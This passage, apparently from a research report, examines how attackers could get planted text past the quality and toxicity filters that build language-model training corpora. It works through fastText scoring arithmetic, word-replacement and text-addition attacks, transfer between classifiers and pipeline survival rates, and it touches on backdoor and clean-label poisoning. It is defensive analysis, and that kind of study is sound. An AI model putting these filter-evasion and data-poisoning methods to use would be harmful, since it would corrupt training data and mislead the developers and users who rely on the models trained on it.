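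Seo and colleagues suggest two causes. News reports are common in web crawls but rare among questions and answers, so the classifier may have learned to associate their style with the "web" class. OpenHermes 2.5 also contains a lot of code and mathematics, which may have led the classifier to give high scores to anything with similar symbols. The second explanation fits the arithmetic of fastText. If a page consists of one token repeated a thousand times, its logit is that token's contribution. Such a page scores 0.993 if the token contributes +5, even though the text is meaningless.

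These examples don't show how often such errors occur, because Seo and colleagues examined only the two extremes and gave no error rate. They also trained their own classifier instead of testing the one Li and colleagues released, and they were arguing for a rival method based on word frequencies. In a full pipeline, rules against symbols and repetition may also remove some of the noise. A filter that makes such errors can still help on average. When Seo and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on Dolma, adding a fastText filter with a different good set raised the average benchmark score from 5.78 to 7.09.

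The classifier's errors can hurt or help planted text. An attacker who writes a convincing news report without checking its score could have it filtered out, because the classifier may have learned to associate news writing with the crawled pages it scores low. But a high score isn't evidence that a page is coherent, let alone true.

A different kind of error is that neural quality filters tend to give very high scores to leaked benchmark questions, which are test questions that someone has posted on the web, often with the answers. A model trained on them can get a misleadingly high test score. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) looked for such questions in public training data in *GAPERON*, their paper on a family of French and English language models of the same name from the research institute Inria. Because the filters favor this text, they write, filtering "may implicitly boost contamination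 levels".

Suppose that 100 pages in a pool of one million contain leaked questions, and that a filter keeps 10 percent of all pages but 80 percent of those 100. The filtered pool then has 80 such pages among 100,000. Their number has fallen by a fifth, but their share has risen from 0.01 percent to 0.08 percent. A filter would have the same effect on planted pages if they scored well. It isn't clear whether number or share matters more for claims without a trigger (see the previous section), so a filter could make that kind of attack stronger.

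A larger share of leaked questions doesn't necessarily change a model much. Li and colleagues searched DCLM's corpus for questions from MMLU and HellaSwag, two common benchmarks, deleted the matches and trained another model. It scored slightly higher than the original, with 52.7 instead of 51.8 on MMLU and 78.4 instead of 77.9 on HellaSwag. Leaked questions therefore probably don't explain DCLM's good results on those two tests.

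Godey and colleagues wanted to avoid overfitting to benchmarks, so they trained a classifier to look for good writing and meaningful content instead of educational value. A language model labelled 500,000 pages as low, medium or high quality, and a smaller neural network learned to predict the labels. In a test on 10,000 pages, the smaller network gave a medium or high label to 37 percent of the pages that the language model had labelled low, but only 5 percent got a high label. That is a good result for a developer who wants better training text on average, but that 5 percent would pass a filter that keeps only pages labelled high, even though nobody wrote them to fool the classifier.

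The language model's instructions listed factual reliability among the criteria, but the smaller network cannot look anything up. It can only learn how pages with a good rating tend to read.

### Toxicity filters

Since quality classifiers aren't trained to detect abuse, some developers add a toxicity filter. The simplest kind, a word list like C4's, is fast and its decisions are easy to explain, but it ignores context. It can remove a medical page, a dictionary or a report on harassment that contains a listed word for a good reason, and miss an insult made up of ordinary words. Developers can also use an existing service, such as Google's SafeSearch, which Penedo and colleagues say was used to remove explicit pages from the corpus for Gopher, an earlier language model.

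Seo and colleagues report that Dolma's developers trained its fastText toxicity filter on the Jigsaw Toxic Comment dataset, which contains online comments that people had labelled for abuse. The score is calculated the same way as for quality, but a high score counts against the text. Because Dolma's filter deletes sentences rather than pages, each average covers far fewer words, and a single insult affects the score much more.

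Suppose an insult contributes +12 to the toxicity logit and every other word contributes −0.5. In a ten-word sentence with one insult, the logit is (12 − 4.5) / 10, or 0.75, and the toxicity score is 0.68. On a 900-word page with only that insult, the logit is about −0.49 and the score is 0.38. With a threshold of 0.5, a filter that scores sentences would delete the sentence, while one that scores pages would keep the whole page.

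A model of this kind can detect combinations of words that a list would miss, and it can pass a harmless sentence that contains a rude word. But it still adds up fixed contributions, so it can have trouble distinguishing "You are an idiot" from "nobody called you an idiot". The two share most of their words, and word pairs help only a little. The model may also be less reliable on text unlike the comments it was trained on, such as fiction or court records.

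Larger neural classifiers process words in context, so in principle they can distinguish an insult from a report about one. They need far more computation, so developers often shorten long pages before scoring them, and the removed text can't affect the score. Scoring a page in segments avoids this but takes more computation.

A larger model also doesn't help if its instructions let a page's quality make up for harmful content. Li and colleagues tested a quality filter in which a language model judged whether a page was suitable for training from its first 1,024 tokens. The instructions listed four criteria, one of which was that the page should be free from harmful content, and told the model to answer yes if the page met most of them. A harmful page could therefore pass if it was well structured, informative and instructive. Li and colleagues didn't adopt this method, but any filter that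 combines harm and quality in one score has the same weakness.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) combines a word list with a neural classifier to filter text that could help someone make biological weapons, rather than abusive text, from a model's training data. The list picks out pages that contain suspicious terms, and only those go to the classifier, which judges them in context. This takes much less computation than running the classifier on every page, and it can keep harmless biology pages that a list alone would discard. But the classifier can't catch a harmful page that the list misses, because that page never reaches it. Neither stage would flag the Tarvel comment, which is polite and about saws.

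## How can wording be changed to move a classifier's score?

The Tarvel employee's 100-token page scores 0.40, and the filter keeps pages that score at least 0.5. To get the page through, the employee has to raise its logit from −0.4 to zero while still praising Tarvel's saws in readable English. Researchers have studied versions of this problem for more than twenty years, first on spam filters and later on classifiers of reviews, news and abusive comments.

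### A search with constraints

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, state the problem formally. They start from a text X that a classifier F labels correctly and look for a changed text X′ with

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X, X′) ≥ ε

Sim measures how similar the two texts are on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε is the lowest similarity the attacker accepts. X′ should also be fluent, and people should give it the same label as X. For a filter with keep threshold t, the first condition becomes score(X′) ≥ t, and the others stay the same.

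The constraints make this hard. Without them, the employee could post one high-scoring word repeated a thousand times, but that page would make no claim about saws. If ε is very close to 1, the employee can change almost nothing, and there may be no version that passes. A success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which changes the researchers allowed.

Programs measure meaning only roughly. Jin and colleagues compared sentence embeddings, which would probably rate "Tarvel saws never rust" and "Tarvel saws rarely rust" as close, although they make different claims. Earlier, in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek instead gave each change a penalty, so that the attacker looks for the text that passes with the lowest total penalty.

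### Replacing words with the weights in hand

An attacker with white-box access can use the gradient, a list of numbers that gives how fast the score would change with each part of the input. Gradients describe small changes, but a word can't change by a small amount. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, got around this by representing each position in a text as a row of zeros with a single 1, in the column of the character or word that stands there. Replacing a with b moves the 1 from column a to column b, and the estimated effect is

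change ≈ gradient at b − gradient at a

One forward and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for every possible replacement, so the attacker doesn't have to score each altered text separately.

In a deep network, the effect of a replacement depends on the rest of the text, including any other replacements, so the estimate can be wrong. The attacker has to recompute it after each change and try several combinations.

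For a fastText classifier without word pairs, the estimate is exact. The logit is L = (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_N) / N, where c_i is the contribution of the i-th word and N is the length of the page, so the gradient for a word w at any position is c_w / N. Replacing a with b changes the logit by (c_b − c_a) / N whatever else is on the page, and the best ten replacements are the ten with the largest differences. Zolotov and Kung showed that such a classifier reduces to one number per word, so an attacker needs only a table of those numbers.

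If the employee replaces ten words that contribute −2 each with ten that contribute +2, each replacement raises the page's total by 4 and its logit (the mean) by 0.04. The ten replacements raise the total from −40 to 0 and the logit from −0.4 to 0, so the page scores 0.5 and passes.

If the classifier also uses word pairs, the attacker can still calculate the result exactly, but can no longer choose each word separately.

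Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a network that reads news stories one character at a time and sorts them into four topics. For more than 90 percent of the stories, the attack made the network choose a wrong topic with at least 90 percent confidence. When the researchers accepted lower confidence, the attack changed about 4 percent of the characters on average. People sorted the altered stories almost as well as the originals, with a median accuracy of 85.7 percent compared with 87.5 percent.

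Replacing whole words was much less effective. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a film-review classifier by replacing one or two words per sentence with words of similar meaning and the same part of speech. The attack succeeded on 2 percent of the sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly.

### Replacing words by repeated scoring

An attacker with black-box access can find the important words in a text by deleting them one at a time and measuring how much the score changes. TextFooler, a program by Jin and colleagues, ranks words this way, then tries synonyms for the highest-ranked ones. It discards synonyms that change the sentence too much and stops when the classifier changes its label.

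The researchers tested TextFooler on BERT, a neural network from Google that processes each word in context. On five sets of reviews and news stories, the program lowered BERT's accuracy from between 86 and 98 percent to between 7 and 19 percent by replacing 6 to 22 percent of the words. Much of the drop came from using the ranking to choose which words to replace. On short film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell to 11.5 percent under the full attack, but only to 68.3 percent when the program chose the same share of words at random.

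TextFooler attacks on BERT needed an average of 166 queries for reviews of about 20 words and 4,403 for news articles of about 885 words. The operator of an online service might become suspicious of thousands of nearly identical requests. An attacker with a public fastText filter could run that many queries privately in a few seconds.

For fastText, seeing exact scores is nearly as useful as having the weights. If deleting one word raises the invented page's logit from −0.400 to about −0.384, the remaining 99 tokens must total about −38, compared with −40 for the original 100, so the deleted word contributed about −2.

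The direction of the change may also matter. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a classifier mistake real news for fake news, but much harder to make it mistake fake news for real news. An attacker has to push a planted page towards the class that the developer wants, which may resemble the harder case. Average success rates on film reviews, where neither class is the trusted one, could therefore overstate how easily a planted page would pass.

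### Adding text instead of changing it

The employee could also leave every sentence alone and add new ones. If the added text has k tokens with a mean contribution of a, the page's logit becomes

L = (−40 + k × a) / (100 + k)

Adding forty tokens of +1 each to a 100-token page with a mean of −0.4 raises its total from −40 to 0. The new mean is 0 / 140 = 0, so the page scores 0.5 and passes. A 900-token page with the same starting mean has a total of −360, so it would need 360 such tokens.

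Added text can never lift a page's mean above the mean of the added text itself. If the filter's threshold were 0.7, a logit of about 0.85, each added token of +1 would exceed the required mean by only 0.15, and the employee would need 834 of them to get a 100-token page past the filter. Replacing words at a gain of 4 each would take 32 replacements, but only thirty words on the page lower its score.

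Spammers were using this method two decades ago. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek studied how many words typical of honest email a spammer would need to add to get half of the blocked spam through. They trained two kinds of filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, mostly on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. Both filters score a message by adding up fixed weights for its words.

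| What the spammer uses | Words to add, naive Bayes | Words to add, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Public word statistics, no test messages | 112 | 149 |
| About 3,000 to 4,000 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| About 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

Adding random dictionary words to a message made it look more like spam, partly because spammers had already been adding random words. Without an attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31 percent less spam than the naive Bayes filter, but it was easier to defeat with test messages because it gave some words very large weights.

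The word counts in the table don't carry over to fastText, because these spam filters add weights up, while fastText averages them. In the spam filters, a good word therefore helps a long message as much as a short one.

Spammers could use the words found through test messages to reduce the amount of blocked spam by 62.5 to 99.9 percent. After Lowd and Meek added altered messages to the training data, the filters again blocked about as much spam as before the attacks. The researchers hoped developers could retrain faster than spammers found new words. An email provider can retrain quickly because its users mark the spam that reaches them, but the developer of a training corpus would first have to find some planted pages, since nobody marks them.

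### Why a higher score is harder to get than the arithmetic suggests

The example assumes that the employee can find ten words that each gain 4 and still fit. But the page has to keep "Tarvel", and it also has to keep "never" if it is to claim that the saws never rust. Synonyms may also gain little, since words with the same meaning often occur in the same kinds of text.

Even a program that checks for meaning and part of speech makes mistakes. In "One man shows the ransom money to the other", TextFooler replaced "shows" with "testify", and elsewhere it replaced "biking" with "motorcycle". Human raters gave the grammar of altered film reviews an average of 4.01 out of 5, compared with 4.22 for the originals, so most errors were mild. Such errors would hardly affect a fastText score, but a filter that measures perplexity might remove the worst of them.

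Some classifiers also use parts of words. Zolotov and Kung mention that fastText can add vectors for short letter sequences within a word. "Sharpening" and "sharpener" share many of these sequences, so swapping them may barely change the score. A misspelled word also keeps part of the original word's contribution to the score. BERT and similar models split rare words into pieces that other words share, which has a similar effect.

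The quality classifier is also only one of several filters. In tests by Graf and colleagues, heuristic filters kept 28.8 percent of the pages with planted comments, while Dolma 3's quality filter kept 47.1 percent. A higher quality score does not help a page that a heuristic filter removes. Dolma 3's quality threshold also depends on the page's topic, which a separate classifier assigns, so a change of wording that raises the quality score could also move the page to a topic with a higher threshold.

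If an attacker adds the same long passage to thousands of pages, a pipeline like Dolma 3's may delete the passage before the quality classifier scores the pages.

### Attacks on toxicity classifiers

In February 2017, Google and its sister company Jigsaw launched Perspective, an online service that scores comments for toxicity. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) attacked it the same month in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*. They took nine abusive phrases from Perspective's website and put dots, spaces or spelling mistakes into the insults. The toxicity scores fell from 79–91 percent to 2–20 percent. When they negated the insults instead, which made the phrases mostly harmless, the scores fell only to 65–84 percent.

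The arithmetic is similar for a word-based classifier. In the earlier example, a ten-word sentence with one insult had a toxicity score of 0.68. If the insult is misspelled and the classifier skips it because it has no vector for it, the other nine words have a mean of −0.5, and the sentence scores 0.38. Hosseini and colleagues suggested running a spelling checker first, although this could cause more false alarms. Misspelling insults would also be of limited use to a poisoner, because a model trained on them might learn the misspellings.

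Later papers differ on how much Perspective improved, but they examine different failures, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020), which is largely about harmless comments that got high scores because they mentioned a race or religion, credits Perspective's makers with great progress within three years. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, tested it on a new benchmark after a major update and still found troubling errors. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026), which concentrates on negated insults, reports no significant improvement since the attack by Hosseini and colleagues.

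Software can repair many spelling tricks, so *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan, 2022) tested whole-word replacements on tweets. The attacks targeted five classifiers: two based on BERT, a vote among three other neural networks, a word list, and Perspective. The attacker could score drafts only with a surrogate for the classifier under attack.

Rusert and colleagues' program found the words that most affected the surrogate classifier's output, either by deleting words or by using a neural network that weights the words in a text. It then tried replacing them with words that had similar vectors. One set of vectors came from ordinary tweets. The researchers made another by training those vectors further on 8.5 million deleted tweets that automatic classifiers had not flagged. They expected many of these tweets to contain insults that the software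 had missed but users or moderators had caught.

The study tested the attacks on two sets of tweets and measured accuracy as the share of offensive tweets that a classifier caught. On OLID, which people labelled by hand, the five classifiers caught 54 to 69 percent before the attacks. The attacks lowered this by 11 to 46 percentage points, and half of them lowered it by at least 24. On SOLID, which was labelled partly by machine, the classifiers started at 82 to 99 percent and lost at least 33 points.

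Human raters then judged 50 altered tweets from SOLID. By majority vote, 35 were easy to read, compared with 37 of the originals. Only 31 fully kept their meaning, while 17 kept part of it and two lost it. The accuracy figures don't reflect this loss of meaning, which affected more than a third of the altered tweets. It may not matter to someone who only wants to be rude, but the Tarvel employee would mind if "never rust" became "seldom stain".

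Rusert and colleagues also tried simpler attacks from earlier papers. Adding one friendly word to a tweet, a minimal good-word attack, lowered accuracy by 14 points on one classifier and not at all on two others. Replacing letters with similar-looking characters lowered accuracy by 37 points on average, but by only 7 when the classifiers first converted unusual characters back. Curation pipelines could add a similar step, but it would not help against ordinary words in ordinary spelling.

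### What recent tests found

Newer classifiers are still vulnerable. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) trained BERT and a related network, RoBERTa, to detect toxic text, and used white-box access to replace words. The attack succeeded on 32.6 to 69.1 percent of the test texts, depending on the network and dataset. They also report that accuracy fell to nearly zero, but this figure seems to count only the texts on which the attack had already worked.

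Most of the successes on one dataset also wouldn't help a poisoner, because they made BERT label harmless comments as toxic. Only 583 of the 7,400 test comments were toxic, but the attack succeeded on 5,026, so at least 4,443 of the successes were on harmless comments. To get text past a toxicity filter, a poisoner needs toxic comments to be labelled harmless, and the overall success rate doesn't show how often the attack achieved that.

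*Evasion Attacks* (2026) describes a small test on DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, trained to detect spam in text messages. In the examples shown, a fixed set of edits barely changed the classifier's confidence. Jin and colleagues similarly found that replacing random words had much less effect than making edits fitted to the classifier. The test is weak evidence of robustness, because a better search might have succeeded, and only a proof could rule that out.

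In the most relevant recent test, *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. They scored both versions with three real quality filters, the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar classifiers from NVIDIA. They gave the model no scores, so it could not search for wording that raised them.

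Rewriting raised the average FineWeb-Edu score from 1.19 to 1.49 and the averages for NVIDIA's two classifiers by slightly more than 0.4. At a threshold of 3, it moved about 6 percent of the pages from rejected to admitted under the FineWeb-Edu classifier, or about 7 percent according to the paper's abstract. The figures for NVIDIA's classifiers were 5 percent and just over 7 percent. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose in all 26 subject areas that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz examined.

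Most rejected pages would still have been rejected, so a single change of style is not a reliable way past these filters. But an attacker who can score drafts could post only the ones that pass. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that automatic rewriting introduces errors, so some pages may have changed in content as well as style.

They traced part of the problem to the ratings used to train such classifiers. Three students rated each of 100 pages by the FineWeb-Edu criteria, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. The gap may be smaller on ordinary pages, because the researchers had picked pages whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting.

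### Writing without an original

Almost all these attacks start with an existing text and try to preserve it, but a poisoner doesn't need to. The Tarvel employee wants one claim to survive and can write the rest of the page from scratch.

Suppose the claim takes 12 tokens that contribute −2 each, or −24 in total. On a 100-token page, the other 88 tokens must average about +0.27 to bring the total to zero. On a 900-token page, the other 888 must average only about +0.03, which is less than the +0.1 that very common words contribute in the invented example. The employee can choose any subject and style for those tokens, whereas TextFooler can only replace words with synonyms.

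When Jin and colleagues dropped the sentence-similarity check but still used synonyms, BERT's accuracy on short film reviews fell from 11.5 to 6.2 percent, and the attack needed about a fifth fewer queries. Writing from scratch relaxes the constraints much further, so published success rates for synonym attacks may underestimate what a poisoner could do against the same classifier.

It is also less clear that the classifier has made a mistake. A film review remains negative after a synonym attack, so a classifier that labels it positive is wrong. But if the employee writes a competent history of saws with one false sentence about Tarvel, the page may have the style the quality classifier was trained to select.

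A poisoner who wants to plant a backdoor has less freedom to reword a page. For example, replacing the random tokens in Souly and colleagues' gibberish documents with good prose would remove the attack.

An attacker may also have to choose wording for its effect on the model. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, used gradients to write 50 training examples that made a sentiment classifier frequently label text containing "James Bond" as positive. None of the examples mentioned the name. An attacker's page also has to pass the filter, but wording tuned for its effect on the model could lower the page's quality score, and rewording the page to raise the score could weaken that effect.

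## Does text tuned to one classifier pass another?

Suppose the Tarvel employee has reworded the 100-token page until a public filter scores it 0.5 and keeps it. The employee can't choose the developer's filter, so the rewording helps only if it transfers, meaning that it also gets the page past that filter.

Sometimes the developer runs the same public classifier that the employee tuned the text to, so the text doesn't have to pass a different one. Godey and colleagues note that developers used DCLM's classifier to filter the training data for OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3. GneissWeb's developers also ran it, as did Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) in *Nemotron-CC*, their paper on a web corpus from NVIDIA. A page gets the same score in all these pipelines if they extract the same text from it, although each developer sets a different threshold.

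### One page, two classifiers

Two fastText classifiers have two tables of word contributions. If a word contributes c in the first and d in the second, the earlier formula for replacing word a with word b gives a different change in each logit:

first: (c_b − c_a) / N  second: (d_b − d_a) / N

The replacement transfers to the extent that the second difference follows the first. In the earlier example, the employee made ten replacements that each gained 4. Suppose that the original page also has a total of −40 under a second classifier, which responds to the same replacements like this:

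| Kind of replacement word | Number | Gain of each, first classifier | Gain of each, second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of the good examples of both | 5 | +4 | +4 |
| Typical of the first classifier's good examples only | 3 | +4 | 0 |
| Typical of the second classifier's ordinary pages | 2 | +4 | −2 |
| Total | 10 | +40 | +16 |

The page's total under the second classifier rises only to −24, which gives a logit of −0.24 and a score of 0.44. At a threshold of 0.5, the page passes the first filter but fails the second.

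The employee chose these ten words because they raised the first classifier's score the most, but some of those large gains came from chance patterns in its training sample. The same words will therefore usually raise another classifier's score less. Researchers call this overfitting to the surrogate.

The more training text or features two classifiers share, the closer their decision boundaries (the dividing lines between kept and rejected pages) tend to lie, so an edit that carries a page across one boundary is more likely to carry it across the other. Developers often reuse both text and features. Su and colleagues trained two classifiers on the same 460,000 pages that Penedo and colleagues had used for FineWeb-Edu, with the same embedding model, and changed only the language models that rated the pages. Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training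 Bilingual Language Models*, kept DCLM's training examples but replaced fastText with a classifier that works on sentence embeddings.

Text tuned to one classifier is less likely to pass another with a different architecture. If a replacement fits badly in its sentence, it may add 4 to the fastText score but nothing to the score from a neural network, which processes words in context.

### Transfer in tests on other classifiers

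The most direct measurements come from the 2022 study of offensive tweets by Rusert and colleagues, where the attacker tuned each tweet to one classifier and then tried it on the others. The table gives the results for the stronger of their two ways of choosing words, with ordinary word vectors. Each number is the percentage-point drop in the share of offensive tweets that a classifier caught. The percentages in the headings are the shares caught before the attack.

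| Tuned on | First BERT (61%) | Second BERT (69%) | Vote of three networks (66%) | Perspective (68%) | Word list (54%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First BERT | – | 41 | 33 | 34 | 24 |
| Second BERT | 28 | – | 33 | 28 | 22 |
| Vote of three networks | 17 | 35 | – | 26 | 19 |
| Perspective | 20 | 36 | 30 | – | 17 |

When Rusert and colleagues tested a classifier on tweets tuned to that same classifier, it caught almost none of them. When the tweets were tuned to a different classifier, the number caught fell by 28 to 59 percent from the number caught before tuning, depending on the pair. An attacker who needs one particular tweet to get through would have roughly even odds at best, but one who can post a thousand would get many through.

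Tuned tweets transferred somewhat better between classifiers with similar architectures. The first BERT classifier lost 28 points on tweets tuned against the other BERT classifier, compared with 17 and 20 on tweets tuned against the rest. The word list, which has no learned boundary, still lost 17 to 24 points, probably because the words that mattered most to the other classifiers were often the insults on the list.

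These figures may understate what a determined attacker could achieve, because the program stopped editing each tweet as soon as the surrogate changed its label, so many tweets had only just crossed the boundary. They may also overstate it, because some altered tweets had lost part of their offensive meaning, and a classifier might be right to pass a milder tweet. The study's second set of word vectors is a less independent test of transfer, because the researchers had used most of the target classifiers to build it.

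*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) reports a related pattern for a different task, choosing which training examples to poison. Choices made with one BERT-like network carried over well to others, but those made with an LSTM, an older design that reads words in sequence, generally carried over less well. But a simple surrogate is not always worse. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026), which tested network traffic rather than prose, reports average success rates against language models of 50.5 percent for a linear surrogate and 50.1 percent for one built from decision trees.

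Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, compared a linear classifier with a neural one on the same altered text. The linear classifier was a logistic regression on weighted counts of words and word pairs, which is fairly similar to fastText. The neural one was DistilBERT. Both were more than 98 percent accurate on ordinary test emails. The researchers then ran both on 275 emails from an older public test set, whose makers had altered the text with TextFooler and three similar programs. Those alterations were not tuned to either classifier, so any effect they had was transfer.

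Accuracy fell to 64.0 percent for the linear classifier and 63.6 percent for DistilBERT. Both misclassified the same 75 emails, while the linear classifier alone misclassified another 24 and DistilBERT alone another 25. If their errors were unrelated, they would share about 36, so the 75 shared errors look like strong evidence of a common weakness.

But most of the errors were false alarms. The linear classifier flagged 78 of the 112 legitimate emails and DistilBERT flagged 85. Because both flagged most of the legitimate mail, chance alone would produce about 61 shared errors. Only 13 percent of the phishing emails got past the linear classifier and 9 percent got past DistilBERT. Ahmed and Pourmoafi also don't report results for the same emails before alteration, so part of the fall may have come from emails that were already unlike the training data. The study therefore provides little evidence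 that text that evades a linear classifier also evades a neural one.

### How far public quality filters agree

How often quality classifiers agree on ordinary pages is indirect evidence of whether text tuned to one will pass another. If two classifiers mostly keep the same pages, a page that passes one has a good chance of passing the other.

Classifiers that share a definition of quality tend to rank text similarly. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) compares small scorers trained on educational-value ratings from three language models. Their Spearman correlations, which compare rankings on a scale from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), were above 0.87. The scorers based on Google's Gemma still gave consistently higher scores than those based on Mistral, and the Llama-based ones gave the lowest on average. A page could therefore rank equally well under all three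 and still pass a fixed threshold, such as 3, under only some of them.

Classifiers with different definitions agree much less. Su and colleagues ran the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers on one Common Crawl snapshot and counted the pages that each rated as high quality:

| Rated high by | Pages | Share of all pages rated high by either |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,152,821 | 10.1% |
| FineWeb-Edu only | 4,022,294 | 35.4% |
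| DCLM only | 6,184,540 | 54.4% |

DCLM's classifier gave a high rating to 22 percent of the pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated high, and FineWeb-Edu's gave a high rating to 16 percent of the pages that DCLM's rated high. In a related test on other snapshots, Su and colleagues found that DCLM's classifier rated 11 percent of all tokens high and FineWeb-Edu's rated 8 percent high. If those shares also hold roughly for pages, the overlap is about twice what chance would produce. Two sets of scores with bell-shaped distributions would overlap this much if their correlation were about 0.25.

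The low overlap is consistent with what the two filters select. *SmolLM2* (2025), which describes a small language model trained on both corpora, characterises FineWeb-Edu's pages as educational and DCLM's as more diverse and conversational. Test models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on school and exam questions, while those trained on DCLM did better on two tests of common sense. Even so, FineWeb-Edu pages score higher on DCLM's classifier than less selectively filtered web text does. Seto and colleagues report that they average 0.113, compared with 0.023 for English pages from mC4, a less selective web corpus.

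Low agreement is common among quality scores in general. *Meta-rater* (2025) compares 25 of them on 200,000 texts. The scores from trained models had correlations below 0.6 with most of the others. A group of scores that used the same method to estimate how closely a text matches a chosen collection had correlations above 0.95 with each other.

Two classifiers can disagree even if both use fastText. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* reports that non-English sites had a median score of 0.29 on DCLM's classifier, while English sites had a median of 0.0005. A fastText quality classifier from the Nemotron-CC project scored English sites higher, at 0.49 compared with 0.37 for non-English ones. This gap hardly matters to the Tarvel employee, because an English pipeline removes most non-English pages anyway, but it shows that two classifiers of the same type can score text very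 differently when neither developer had that text in mind.

Godey and colleagues found a similar gap for English documents made from benchmark questions. They hid 35 of these among 99,965 FineWeb pages and ranked the whole set with four classifiers. The DCLM classifier ranked them so high that keeping only the top 5 percent of the set would make them about twenty times as common, close to the maximum possible. Godey and colleagues' own classifier, which selects for good writing, did not favour them much.

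An attacker who has checked a page against only one filter can't assume it will pass another, because the classifiers' agreement is low. Going by the figures of Su and colleagues, a page that DCLM's classifier rates high has about a one in six chance of being rated high by FineWeb-Edu's. But that figure describes pages that nobody tuned to a classifier. A tuned page could do worse if its score depends on words that raise only the DCLM score, or better if its author wrote the kind of clear explanation that both classifiers rate high.

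Low agreement between classifiers helps the attacker when a developer keeps any page that at least one of them rates highly. Su and colleagues wanted a larger corpus, so they gave each page the highest of its three classifier ranks, which means a planted page has to do well on only one of the three. Using the highest rank raised the share of text rated high to 25 percent, from between 9 and 14 percent for each classifier alone.

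### Transfer between pretraining filters

The clearest recent evidence that tuning text to one quality scorer can help it with another comes from fine-tuning data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* that more than 90 percent of one group of poisoned samples tuned to a quality scorer remained after that scorer removed 90 percent of the data. These samples also kept an advantage over other poisoned samples under two further scorers.

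Web-scale filtering is a harder setting for the attacker. The fine-tuning set had 2,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned, and the strictest selection kept 200, nearly half of them poisoned. Nobody could plant a comparable share of a crawl with billions of pages. A fine-tuning sample also reaches the scorer exactly as written, whereas a web page must first pass the other steps of the curation pipeline. All three scorers in the study learned from language models' ratings, so they probably agree with each other more than the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers do.

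No published test appears to measure whether text tuned to pass one fastText pretraining filter also passes another. The rewriting experiment by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz comes closest, but none of its three filters uses fastText. All three share an embedding model, so their similar results provide little more evidence than a single result would. The experiment also didn't tune text to any filter, so it measured a preference the filters share rather than whether tuning text to one helps it pass another.

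The existing evidence supports only a guess. Transfer is probably strong between two fastText filters trained on similar good examples, because their tables of contributions should be similar. It is probably much weaker between filters that agree as little as DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's. To measure transfer, researchers would have to tune pages on one filter and compare how many pass a second filter before and after tuning, using the threshold its developers use. Without the count from before tuning, pages that would have passed anyway would be counted as successful transfer.

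## How often would planted text survive a full public pipeline?

Passing a quality classifier is only one of the steps into a corpus. Graf and colleagues used a method they call HalfLife to measure the steps in sequence for comments and advertisements, two kinds of text that outsiders can put on other people's pages.

### Comments on other people's pages

The attacker in this study runs a program that posts comments on many websites, much as a social media botnet operator does, but the comments are meant for crawlers to collect. The chance that a comment aimed at a randomly chosen page ends up in the corpus is the product introduced earlier, P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered), where each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

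Graf and colleagues searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl for traces of commenting software and detected comments on 3.4 percent. They also replaced the real comments on saved pages with test comments and ran the pages through the extractor that DCLM and Dolma 3 use. The extractor kept 71.9 percent of the test comments.

To estimate the third term, they ran the extracted text through Dolma 3's filters, which together kept 5.5 percent of the pages. The table applies the rate at each step to a million crawled pages.

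| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Extractor keeps the comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Heuristic filters keep the page | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Language filters keep the page | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Quality classifier keeps the page | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The result is about 0.13 percent, or one page in 750. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15 percent, but the measured values multiply to 0.13.)

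Most of the pages the filters removed would have failed even without the test comments. The filters passed 7.2 percent of pages with their original comments and 5.5 percent with the test comments. Graf and colleagues don't consider the difference significant. If both figures come from all of the roughly 4,400 pages that should have reached the filters, a gap this large would rarely occur by chance, so the test comments may have hurt their pages slightly. The pages were not unusual to begin with. The heuristic and language filters together kept 11.6 percent of them, and Ettinger and colleagues report that similar filters kept 15.4 percent of all the documents in their crawls.

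### One page in 750, or one comment in 25

The 0.13 percent figure is for randomly chosen pages, 96.6 percent of which have no comments. Someone posting a comment can see whether a page accepts them and would skip pages that don't. Without the first term, the product is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 3.9 percent, so about one in 25 comments already on a page survives.

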